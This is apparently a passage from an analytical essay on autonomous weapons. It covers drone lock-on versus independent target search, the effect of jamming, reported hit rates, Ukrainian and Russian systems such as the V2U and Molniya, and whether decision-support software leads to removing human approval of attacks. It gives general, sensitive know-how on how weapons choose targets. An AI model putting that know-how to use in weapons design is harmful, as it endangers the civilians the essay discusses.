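| Independent search | Drone | Drone | Drone | From launch |

Only the independent search clearly meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone that proposes targets is semi-autonomous in American terms as long as an operator selects each one. But if only a software setting stops it from attacking unconfirmed targets, it might, like the Altius, already be autonomous under the international definition.

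A weapon that can lock on to a target needs a recogniser that can find objects such as lorries before it can propose targets to an operator. Letting it search independently may then require little more than removing the operator's confirmation, although making it do so reliably is much harder.

A drone can fly autonomously without choosing its own target. Ukraine's Lyutyi drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to Russian oil refineries and can fly parts of these routes by themselves. But people choose the refinery, and one operator described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. According to CSIS, the final approach is mainly manual.

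### Holding a target and choosing one

Lock-on counts as human selection because the drone attacks what the pilot marked. But the pilot marks a patch of an image, and the software has to identify which patch shows the same object in each new frame. This is usually easy, but if a marked lorry drives under trees and two lorries come out, the software has to pick one of them.

Combat footage from January 2024 shows how onboard target recognition can go wrong. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Although nobody had chosen the debris as a target, most people would call this a miss, like a shell landing in the wrong field. They might see it differently if the drone had switched to a passing bus.

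*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. The drone therefore cannot detect that it has switched from a tank to a bus. A drone with a recogniser could break off the attack, but it could also use the recogniser to search for tanks by itself.

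The length of the hold matters too. ZIR System advertises autonomous operation from up to three kilometres away. At 72 kilometres per hour, the weapon would take two and a half minutes to cover that distance, compared with 15 seconds from 300 metres. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot see a crew surrender in that time or stop the attack.

A practical way to tell whether a drone is selecting targets or only tracking the one its pilot chose is to look at what it does when it loses that target. It has begun selecting targets if it looks for another vehicle of the same kind instead of breaking off.

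Loose use of the word "autonomous" makes the dispute worse. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its armed forces often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* likewise warns that "autonomous" often describes platforms that follow pre-programmed instructions.

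Even specialists use "autonomy" in two senses. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but they also call a Russian drone, the V2U, fully autonomous. These statements are compatible if the first refers to a drone that plans an entire mission from a goal and the second to one that selects and attacks targets without an operator. The legal definitions require only the second capability.

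### Why jamming rewards delegation

A jammer disrupts a drone's radio link with noise. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A manually steered drone therefore loses contact with its pilot just before impact, when steering matters most. With lock-on, the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammed area and let the drone steer itself the rest of the way. Lock-on also helps when a hill or building blocks the signal as the drone descends.

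Jamming along the front line is a different problem, because the link may fail before the pilot has seen any target. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained of this in 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Lock-on can't help in that case, because the pilot has to see a target to mark it.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the location of the jammers changes the share of flights that hit a proper target, and with it the incentive. Suppose the link holds for the last 300 metres in 25% of flights, a drone with a target in view hits it 75% of the time whether a pilot or software is steering, and a drone searching on its own needs no link but picks a proper target only 70% of the time.

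| | Link survives the journey in 80% of flights | Link survives the journey in 30% of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Manual steering | 15% | 6% |
| Lock-on | 60% | 23% |
| Independent search | 53% | 53% |

If the enemy jams only near its equipment, the army gets the most hits by leaving the choice to the pilot. If the enemy also jams the front line heavily, the army would more than double its hits by giving the choice to the drone. But if the drone always attacks something, it would also hit the wrong object in about 23% of flights. An army that counted only successful strikes would not notice these mistakes.

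The V2U seems to reflect this incentive. Examples that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, according to Bondar. Without such a link, the drone has no control signal for an enemy to jam, and the people who launched it cannot call it back.

An army can keep a human pilot in control despite jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The pilot can then choose the target and steer until impact. The cable adds weight and limits range and payload, but the rapid spread of such drones from 2024 shows that armies will accept these drawbacks when automatic guidance works badly. They have less reason to do so as guidance improves.

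Armies also want to save labour. Bondar and Mande estimate that a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Flying the drone by hand takes long practice, while soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day on average, according to CSIS.

### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

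CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed for each successful strike from nearly seven to about 1.3.

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a higher starting success rate of 30 to 50%, rising to around 80% with guidance. Pilot skill may explain the difference. Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10 to 15% of missions, while highly skilled pilots usually reach 30 to 50%. On these figures, the guidance makes an ordinary pilot about five times as successful and a skilled one about twice as successful.

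CSIS's figures are estimates from people who use or make the drones, not results of controlled trials. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, but it is unclear what counts as an attempt. If 100 drones take off, 40 get close enough to lock on and 30 hit, the success rate is 30% per launch but 75% per lock-on. Comparing the 75% with a per-launch rate for manually controlled drones would exaggerate the benefit. "Success" can also mean hitting a tank without destroying it, and the figures do not include how often a drone struck the wrong object.

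In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told an interviewer that the technology was still "raw". The manufacturer said it had trouble following moving targets and could not recognise objects from 500 metres with the cameras on small drones. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Manufacturers use different cameras and software, and those selling a product have a reason to quote its best performance.

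Euromaidan Press reports that in a more recent trial, Ukraine's Bulava strike drone hit its target in all five launches in the Donetsk region, despite camouflage and intense jamming. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A weapon that hits 55% of the time would hit five out of five in about one in 20 such trials. The trial also didn't compare automatic guidance with manual steering, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the automatic guidance.

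### What Ukraine uses

The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian drones lock onto a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. By mid-2026, Bondar and Mande considered automatic target recognition and help with navigation "already routine" in Ukraine.

In July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described attacks by such drones on Russian supply lines. Dozens of Ukrainian units now use an AI drone named Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The share of Ukrainian drones with these functions is unclear, but the sceptical judgement of June 2025 is out of date for lock-on.

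The targets have also changed, and the drones now attack supply vans, which are much harder than tanks to tell from civilian vehicles. A pilot who picks each van can consider where it came from and whether civilians still use the road. A drone that searched for vans by itself would need some other way to tell supply vans from civilian vehicles.

Ukraine has also tested drones that search for targets independently. In May 2025 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a mothership drone that carries two attack drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered its actual effectiveness and autonomy unclear because testing was still under way. The Occam software for Ukrainian drones also searches for targets independently.

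CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as would make them more effective but intended to keep people in charge of decisions to attack. That intention may not last. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, told the BBC that soldiers will eventually just press a button in an app, and the drone will find the target, bomb it and assess the damage. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

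### What Russia uses

Russia has put simple terminal guidance into cheap, mass-produced drones. Volunteers first built the Molniya in garages from foam and plywood, at a reported cost of about $300. The state later paid for mass production. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each. Bondar wrote in April 2026 that all Molniya versions then in mass production had basic AI functions as standard.

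Russian claims about more advanced drones warrant caution. One Lancet operator said that a function called "Ira" takes over near the end of an attack. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet striking a fast naval drone thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to impact. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted coordinated swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no verifiable evidence that Russia has used them in combat.

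Russia has also begun adding AI to its long-range Shahed drones. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. It says the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, can detect and strike targets on its own.

The V2U, which carries a warhead of up to three kilograms, is the strongest case of independent search in combat. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon. In May 2025 Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, apparently of the same model, in groups of two to six. According to the Institute for the Study of War, these drones needed no operator to authorise the final strike.

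The later V2Us had no modem, so nobody controlled them in flight, but they could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, as a cruise missile can, rather than choosing their own targets. The evidence that they chose targets comes from Ukrainian examination of the V2U's software and from its behaviour. In the most striking report, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. An operator might have redirected them, since drones recovered in the following two months still had modems. This incident alone does not prove autonomous target selection, but the evidence as a whole makes it probable.

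How the V2U tells targets apart is also unclear. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the drone classifies them. Bondar writes that it picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion, without understanding what they are. If Bondar is right, the drone cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, and its users could use it lawfully only where there are almost no civilians. Bondar reports that Russia has continued to use and develop the V2U despite civilian casualties.

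### Training on video from the war

The war in Ukraine produces enormous amounts of training material. In 2022 the Avengers team, part of the Ukrainian defence ministry's Delta project, began training recognition models on video from roadside cameras. This video became less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and no longer drove freely along the main roads. The team then switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and from different angles.

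According to CSIS, Avengers set common rules for labelling footage and kept a separate test set with tanks painted in other colours, hidden in bushes or covered by nets. Approved companies can train their software inside the ministry's protected system, using footage that matches their own drone's camera and usual altitude. Avengers also found that several small recognisers, each trained for a particular kind of footage, worked better than one large one. These practices address the weaknesses that published tests found with new angles and camouflage.

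Foreign companies also want the footage. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to train AI for drones. But much of any such collection is likely to show the same fields and kinds of vehicle repeatedly, so the number of hours is a poor measure of how well a recogniser would work in another country.

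A recogniser trained on front-line footage can also learn to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Where most inhabitants have fled, almost every vehicle is military, so a model that treats all vans as targets will make few mistakes in tests on the same footage. It would make many more in an inhabited town. Video of past strikes shows what pilots attacked, but not whether they were right to attack it. If engineers label everything the pilots hit as a proper target, the software will learn to repeat the pilots' errors.

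### Older weapons that choose their own targets

Weapons could select targets long before they could recognise objects such as lorries in video. The Harpy drone homes in on radar signals, and the Phalanx gun fires at fast objects whose course threatens its ship. Both identify targets by a signature, a measurable property such as a radio signal or speed, and neither needs a neural network.

These signatures are closely tied to what makes the target military. Few civilian devices emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, and hardly any civilian object flies at a warship just above the waves at missile speed. A ship's gun also protects a small area that the crew can watch, and they can turn the gun off when friendly aircraft approach. Mistakes still happen, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

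| Weapon | What triggers an attack | What else could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Pressure or contact | Anyone who steps on it |
| Anti-radar munition | A radar signal | A friendly radar or a decoy transmitter |
| Ship's defensive gun | A fast object approaching the ship | A friendly missile or aircraft |
| Drone searching for tanks | The image of a tank | A friendly or abandoned tank, or a decoy |
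| Drone searching for lorries | The image of a lorry | Any civilian lorry |

Suppose 10 army lorries and 90 civilian ones use a road. A drone that recognised lorries perfectly and attacked the first one it met would hit an army lorry only 10% of the time. If it searched for tanks instead and recognised them reliably, it would rarely attack a civilian vehicle.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) calls for rules that separate weapons using modern AI from older autonomous ones, because AI brings new risks, including poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings. The distinction is useful, but older weapons are not necessarily safer. A landmine contains no AI and cannot tell a soldier from a child, while an AI-guided drone that attacks only tanks in an evacuated area might endanger few civilians.

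Simmons-Edler's point about unfamiliar surroundings still matters. Snow hardly changes a radar's signal, so a crew can expect an anti-radar munition to work about as well in winter as in summer, but Maven reportedly recognised far fewer tanks in snow. A commander who sends out a drone that recognises targets from images therefore needs to know how well it performs in the season and landscape where it will be used, as well as what it is supposed to attack.

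## The argument that decision support leads to autonomous weapons

Some weapons already choose their own targets, but that alone does not show that decision-support software led armies to build them. Writers who expect one to lead to the other rarely set out every step. An early version of the argument, Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), pointed to weapons that people still controlled but that could work without them. Later critics added arguments about staff software, speed and law. Together, their reasoning has five premises. The weak and strong forms of the claim about human control need different ones:

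| Premise | Weak: people approve attacks but decide less | Strong: people stop approving each attack, partly because of decision aids |
|---|---|---|
| The same recognition and ranking software can serve a screen or a weapon | Not needed | Needed |
| As software speeds up targeting, the human part shrinks to approval | Needed | Needed |
| Approval that rarely changes the outcome is cheap to remove | Not needed | Needed |
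| Jamming and rivals' adoption make removal attractive | Not needed | Needed |
| No effective rule prevents removal | Not needed | Needed |

The weak conclusion can be true even if four of the five premises are false, but the strong conclusion requires all five to be true. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%.

Autonomous weapons that came only from jamming and permissive rules would not support the strong conclusion.

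### One program for a screen or a weapon

Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving into a target, are the best evidence that the same technology can work with or without a person's approval. Bode (2025) finds in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that manufacturers mostly describe them as having a person in or on the loop, but that most appear to have a "latent capability" to attack without human authorisation.

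The best-known case is the Turkish Kargu-2. A United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, but before the report STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement does not prove that anyone used the autonomous mode in Libya, but it suggests that the two accounts may differ only on which mode the weapon was set to.

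The Polish Warmate 2, which Global Issues cites, is a weaker example. An operator flies it until someone has identified a target, and it can then continue by itself, which seems closer to lock-on than to choosing a target. The Brimstone missile fits the argument better because it can search an assigned area for a predefined type of target.

Simmons-Edler would apply the same oversight to weapons and advisory software whenever AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, and lists Lavender and Maven alongside armed drones. This is a reasonable way to decide which systems need inspection. But because the definition already counts decision aids as autonomous weapons, it can't be used as evidence that one leads to the other.

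The main objection is that an autonomous weapon needs a much more accurate recogniser than a system that shows alerts to an analyst. Most of the alerts from the launcher detector described earlier were wrong. An analyst might tolerate that error rate, but an army could not accept it in a weapon that attacks every alert.

An army could send the location of everyone the ranking software scores above the cut-off directly to a launcher. The software would not need to be inside the missile, whose camera cannot see a person's score.

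The premise is well supported for recognition software. It is technically plausible for ranking software, but the published accounts of Lavender and Maven all describe a person involved after the software produces a list and before a weapon is used.

### How speed reduces the human part

Schwarz (2025) argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that the person who administers a calculation about who may die becomes a "functional element" in a data system, and that AI's emphasis on speed is "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a legal version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warning that speed, scale and cognitive biases can together undermine the precautions the law requires before an attack.

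The source of time pressure matters. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent pressure from pressure that an organisation creates. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and commanders cannot extend that time. In Gaza, they see pressure from commanders who expected staff to keep up with the software. One Israeli source said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

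Faster software does not always help, even when time pressure is inherent. If a warning program detects a launch five minutes sooner than people would, but officers need six minutes to rule out a false alarm, leaders have a minute less to decide than they would without the program. Skipping the check would give them more time, but they might then be deciding how to respond to a false alarm.

There are good objections to the premise. In experiments, military users often rejected a machine's advice, so approval is not always automatic. Decision aids can also inform judgement. In a critical policy note, even HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, accepts that they can improve situational awareness and help prevent violations of the law, though it worries that they may reduce proportionality to a calculation.

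Schwarz's claim about speed is also too strong, because commanders can spend the time that software saves on longer reviews instead of more targets.

Schwarz concludes more narrowly, in Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*, that the Gaza systems "marginalise human agency" but are not autonomous weapons. The insiders' accounts of Lavender support that description, at least for some units and some weeks. There is therefore good evidence that what the premise describes can happen under pressure for more targets, but not that the software necessarily causes it.

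### What removing approval would save

Few writers state outright that an approval step becomes easy to remove once it rarely changes anything. Bode comes closest, arguing that parties to a war may eventually use any capability they have, even a latent one.

Suppose officers at two headquarters each review 1,000 recommendations and refuse ten, all of them wrong. The first headquarters has excellent software, while the second has poor software and careless reviewers:

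| | Good software | Poor software, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongful attacks with approval | 2 | 190 |
| Wrongful attacks without approval | 12 | 200 |

Removing approval adds ten wrongful attacks at each headquarters, so an army that looked only at refusals would think removal does equally little harm at both. But the second headquarters could prevent far more harm by improving its review, because 190 errors still get through. A low refusal rate may be a reason to repair the approval step instead of removing it.

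Removing careless approvals would sacrifice little, but it would also save little time. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take about five and a half hours of work. Removing them brings a large military benefit only if seconds matter or if the weapon cannot contact the person who approves.

Commanders also have reasons to value control, since they want weapons to follow their plan, avoid their own troops and stop when orders change. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) notes that states call teams of people and machines their "default approach" in recent policies. These policies are evidence of what governments intend, but not of how much the human member of the team decides.

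Villar criticizes human approval for making decision aids look legitimate. If she is right, a government has a reason to keep the approval step even when it changes no decisions.

### What the public accepts

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide some evidence of that political value. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

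In every country, people gave the lowest score to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They were more willing to accept AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack. The drop in support from human-supervised to autonomous uses was larger when the AI could kill than when it could not.

The opposition was mild, however. The average score for the autonomous system was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The middle of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5.) People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions gave this system lower scores, but belief in the benefits of AI predicted support for it about four times as strongly as this objection predicted opposition.

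The question may also have made autonomy sound more acceptable by describing a "defense system". Jungherr and colleagues expect a stronger link between principled objections and opposition when the question is about an offensive weapon. The survey took place before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and it did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

These attitudes give governments a reason to keep a person in the process, but little reason to make that person's review thorough. They therefore do more to prevent the strong outcome than the weak one. The premise that approval is easy to remove is only partly supported. Removing it takes little labour, but it may be politically difficult and often brings little military benefit.

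### Half a century of automatic air defence

Ship and air defences are the most obvious historical objection to the argument. Bode traces their automation to the 1960s, when navies feared that people would react too slowly to low-flying missiles. By the late 1970s, guns such as the Phalanx had automatic modes. Yet armies kept people choosing targets for most bombs, shells and missiles, which suggests that automatic modes in some weapons do not inevitably lead to autonomy in others.

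Bode replies that air defence changed what governments accept as human control. Operators became supervisors who might have nothing to do for hours and then only a couple of seconds to decide. In the French Crotale system, software selects a sensor and the operator has limited time to override the choice. Bode cites an estimate that 89 states have air-defence systems. Over decades, the ordinary use of these systems made a reduced human role seem "appropriate", although no government set out to create that standard. Bode sees the same pattern in loitering munitions, which at least 15 armed forces use.

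American policy partly supports this reply, because the exemption for supervised defences in Directive 3000.09 made a written rule out of a practice that began as a response to fast missiles. But the limits of that exemption show that officials also restricted the use of the lower standard.

Bode's analysis of air defence rests on three downed airliners and two cases of friendly fire. Because these cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they can show how human supervision fails but not how often. They also differ in how much the automation contributed. The *Vincennes* crew, for example, misread accurate data.

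Bode's reply therefore supports the weak conclusion more than the strong one. It explains how armies can come to accept a smaller human role without ever deciding to, but air defence shows that an automatic mode can stay confined to a narrow use for decades, especially when the targets are fast, distinctive and rarely civilian.

### Rivals, jamming and the slowest step

Armies have stronger reasons to stop requiring human approval when a weapon loses contact with its operator. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that jamming drives the development of weapons that can keep fighting when cut off, and that pressure to match an enemy's speed gradually erodes human decision-making. ARI, an American AI policy group, considers lost communications the best military case for autonomy but also the most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weapon.

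According to Simmons-Edler, uncertainty about how well autonomous weapons work may lead rival governments to overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and each side's spending then gives the other a reason to spend more.

Decision support may add to the pressure to remove human approval by making it the slowest step. Suppose a staff takes 60 minutes to find a missile launcher and choose a weapon, and an officer takes two more to approve the attack. Removing approval would shorten the process by about 3%. If software cuts the first 60 minutes to two, removing approval would cut the total from four minutes to two. The officer still takes two minutes, but now looks like the bottleneck. Amoroso and colleagues describe such a bottleneck in Gaza, where software produced targets faster than people could review them.

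Even then, the two minutes matter only if the launcher is likely to leave in that time. An army could also save time by moving the officer closer to the analysts, preparing approvals in advance or letting a more junior officer decide. Jamming may cut a drone's link to its pilot, which gives an army a reason to let the drone attack without the pilot's decision. That reason does not apply to the officer at headquarters, who usually works on the same network as the software.

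### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is building an institution that could strengthen these pressures. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

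Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that requires officials to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

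None of this amounts to a decision to remove human approval. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. But the plans mostly concern buying drones, adapting them quickly and training people to use them. The memo's mission statement refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and "autonomous" here, as in Ukraine, often means little more than "unmanned".

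The command could still increase the pressure indirectly. ARI warns that as a military programme gains supporters and forces come to depend on it, limits become harder to impose. Crew numbers may matter too. If a strike with one small drone takes four people, 1,000 simultaneous strikes would take 4,000. Automating flight and navigation would reduce that number and still leave the choice of target to a person, but a force short of operators might be tempted to automate that choice too.

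The premise that removing human control is attractive is well supported for drones that face heavy jamming and for defences against very fast weapons. It is much less well supported for headquarters targeting, where communications usually work and armies can save time in other ways.

### Whether drones needed decision support at all

A rival explanation is that jamming and cheap computing led to autonomy in drones, and would have done so without Maven and Lavender. Wood and colleagues treat the two developments separately, discussing target recommendation as a form of decision support and "last mile targeting" as a function of weapons that may lose contact with their operators.

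If decision aids were the main cause of the move to autonomous weapons, the armies that use these aids most should be among the first to remove human approval, probably in the systems where officers have become used to accepting recommendations. If jamming were the main cause, armies should remove approval first from drones whose links fail, and they should be less interested in autonomy when their links work.

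The public evidence fits jamming better than decision support as the explanation for autonomous weapons. Russia's V2U, the strongest case of a drone searching for targets on its own, had no external link in its later versions. Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies kept pilots in control of drones with fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. American commanders, who rely heavily on Maven, say that people still decide on every strike. Cheap computing also helps explain why autonomous weapons appeared when they did, since it put AI functions into drones as cheap as the Molniya.

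This test is rough because it uses few cases and the most relevant records are secret. The two histories also overlap. For example, Delta's Avengers team let drone companies train their software on its labelled video. Decision support therefore probably made target recognition in drones cheaper and better by supplying data and expertise.

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons share technology, but this does not show that commanders stopped asking officers for approval because the officers had approved so many recommendations. Jamming better explains why Ukrainian and Russian engineers moved decisions into the drone, while decision support helps explain how some of them were able to do it.

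### Rules against removing approval

Simmons-Edler argues that no binding standards govern how states design, test or deploy military AI. The gap is wider for decision aids, which the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* describes as "largely unregulated". Dorsey and Bo think that decision aids have escaped attention partly because people see them as simply helping a human.

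The premise overstates the gap if it means that no rules apply. The general law on attacks still applies, and so does the American requirement for senior review, although officials can waive that requirement and a defence secretary can rewrite it.

ARI proposes a stronger rule, in which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. This would make it harder to remove the human decision, but five seconds is too short to review an unfamiliar target. Commanders would also be most tempted to use the waivers when armies most want autonomy.

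A rule can preserve control without an approval step. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2025) argues that people can remain in control of an autonomous system, and responsible for it, if they use it to extend their own will. The commander in the earlier example, who sent a weapon to search evacuated farmland for half an hour, did this by setting limits in advance. Such limits would not make the strong conclusion false, because nobody would approve each attack, but they would make it less alarming.

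The evidence largely supports the premise. No international rule yet requires a person to approve each attack. The United States requires a senior review that would probably slow the removal of human approval, but the review would not stop a government that had decided to remove it.
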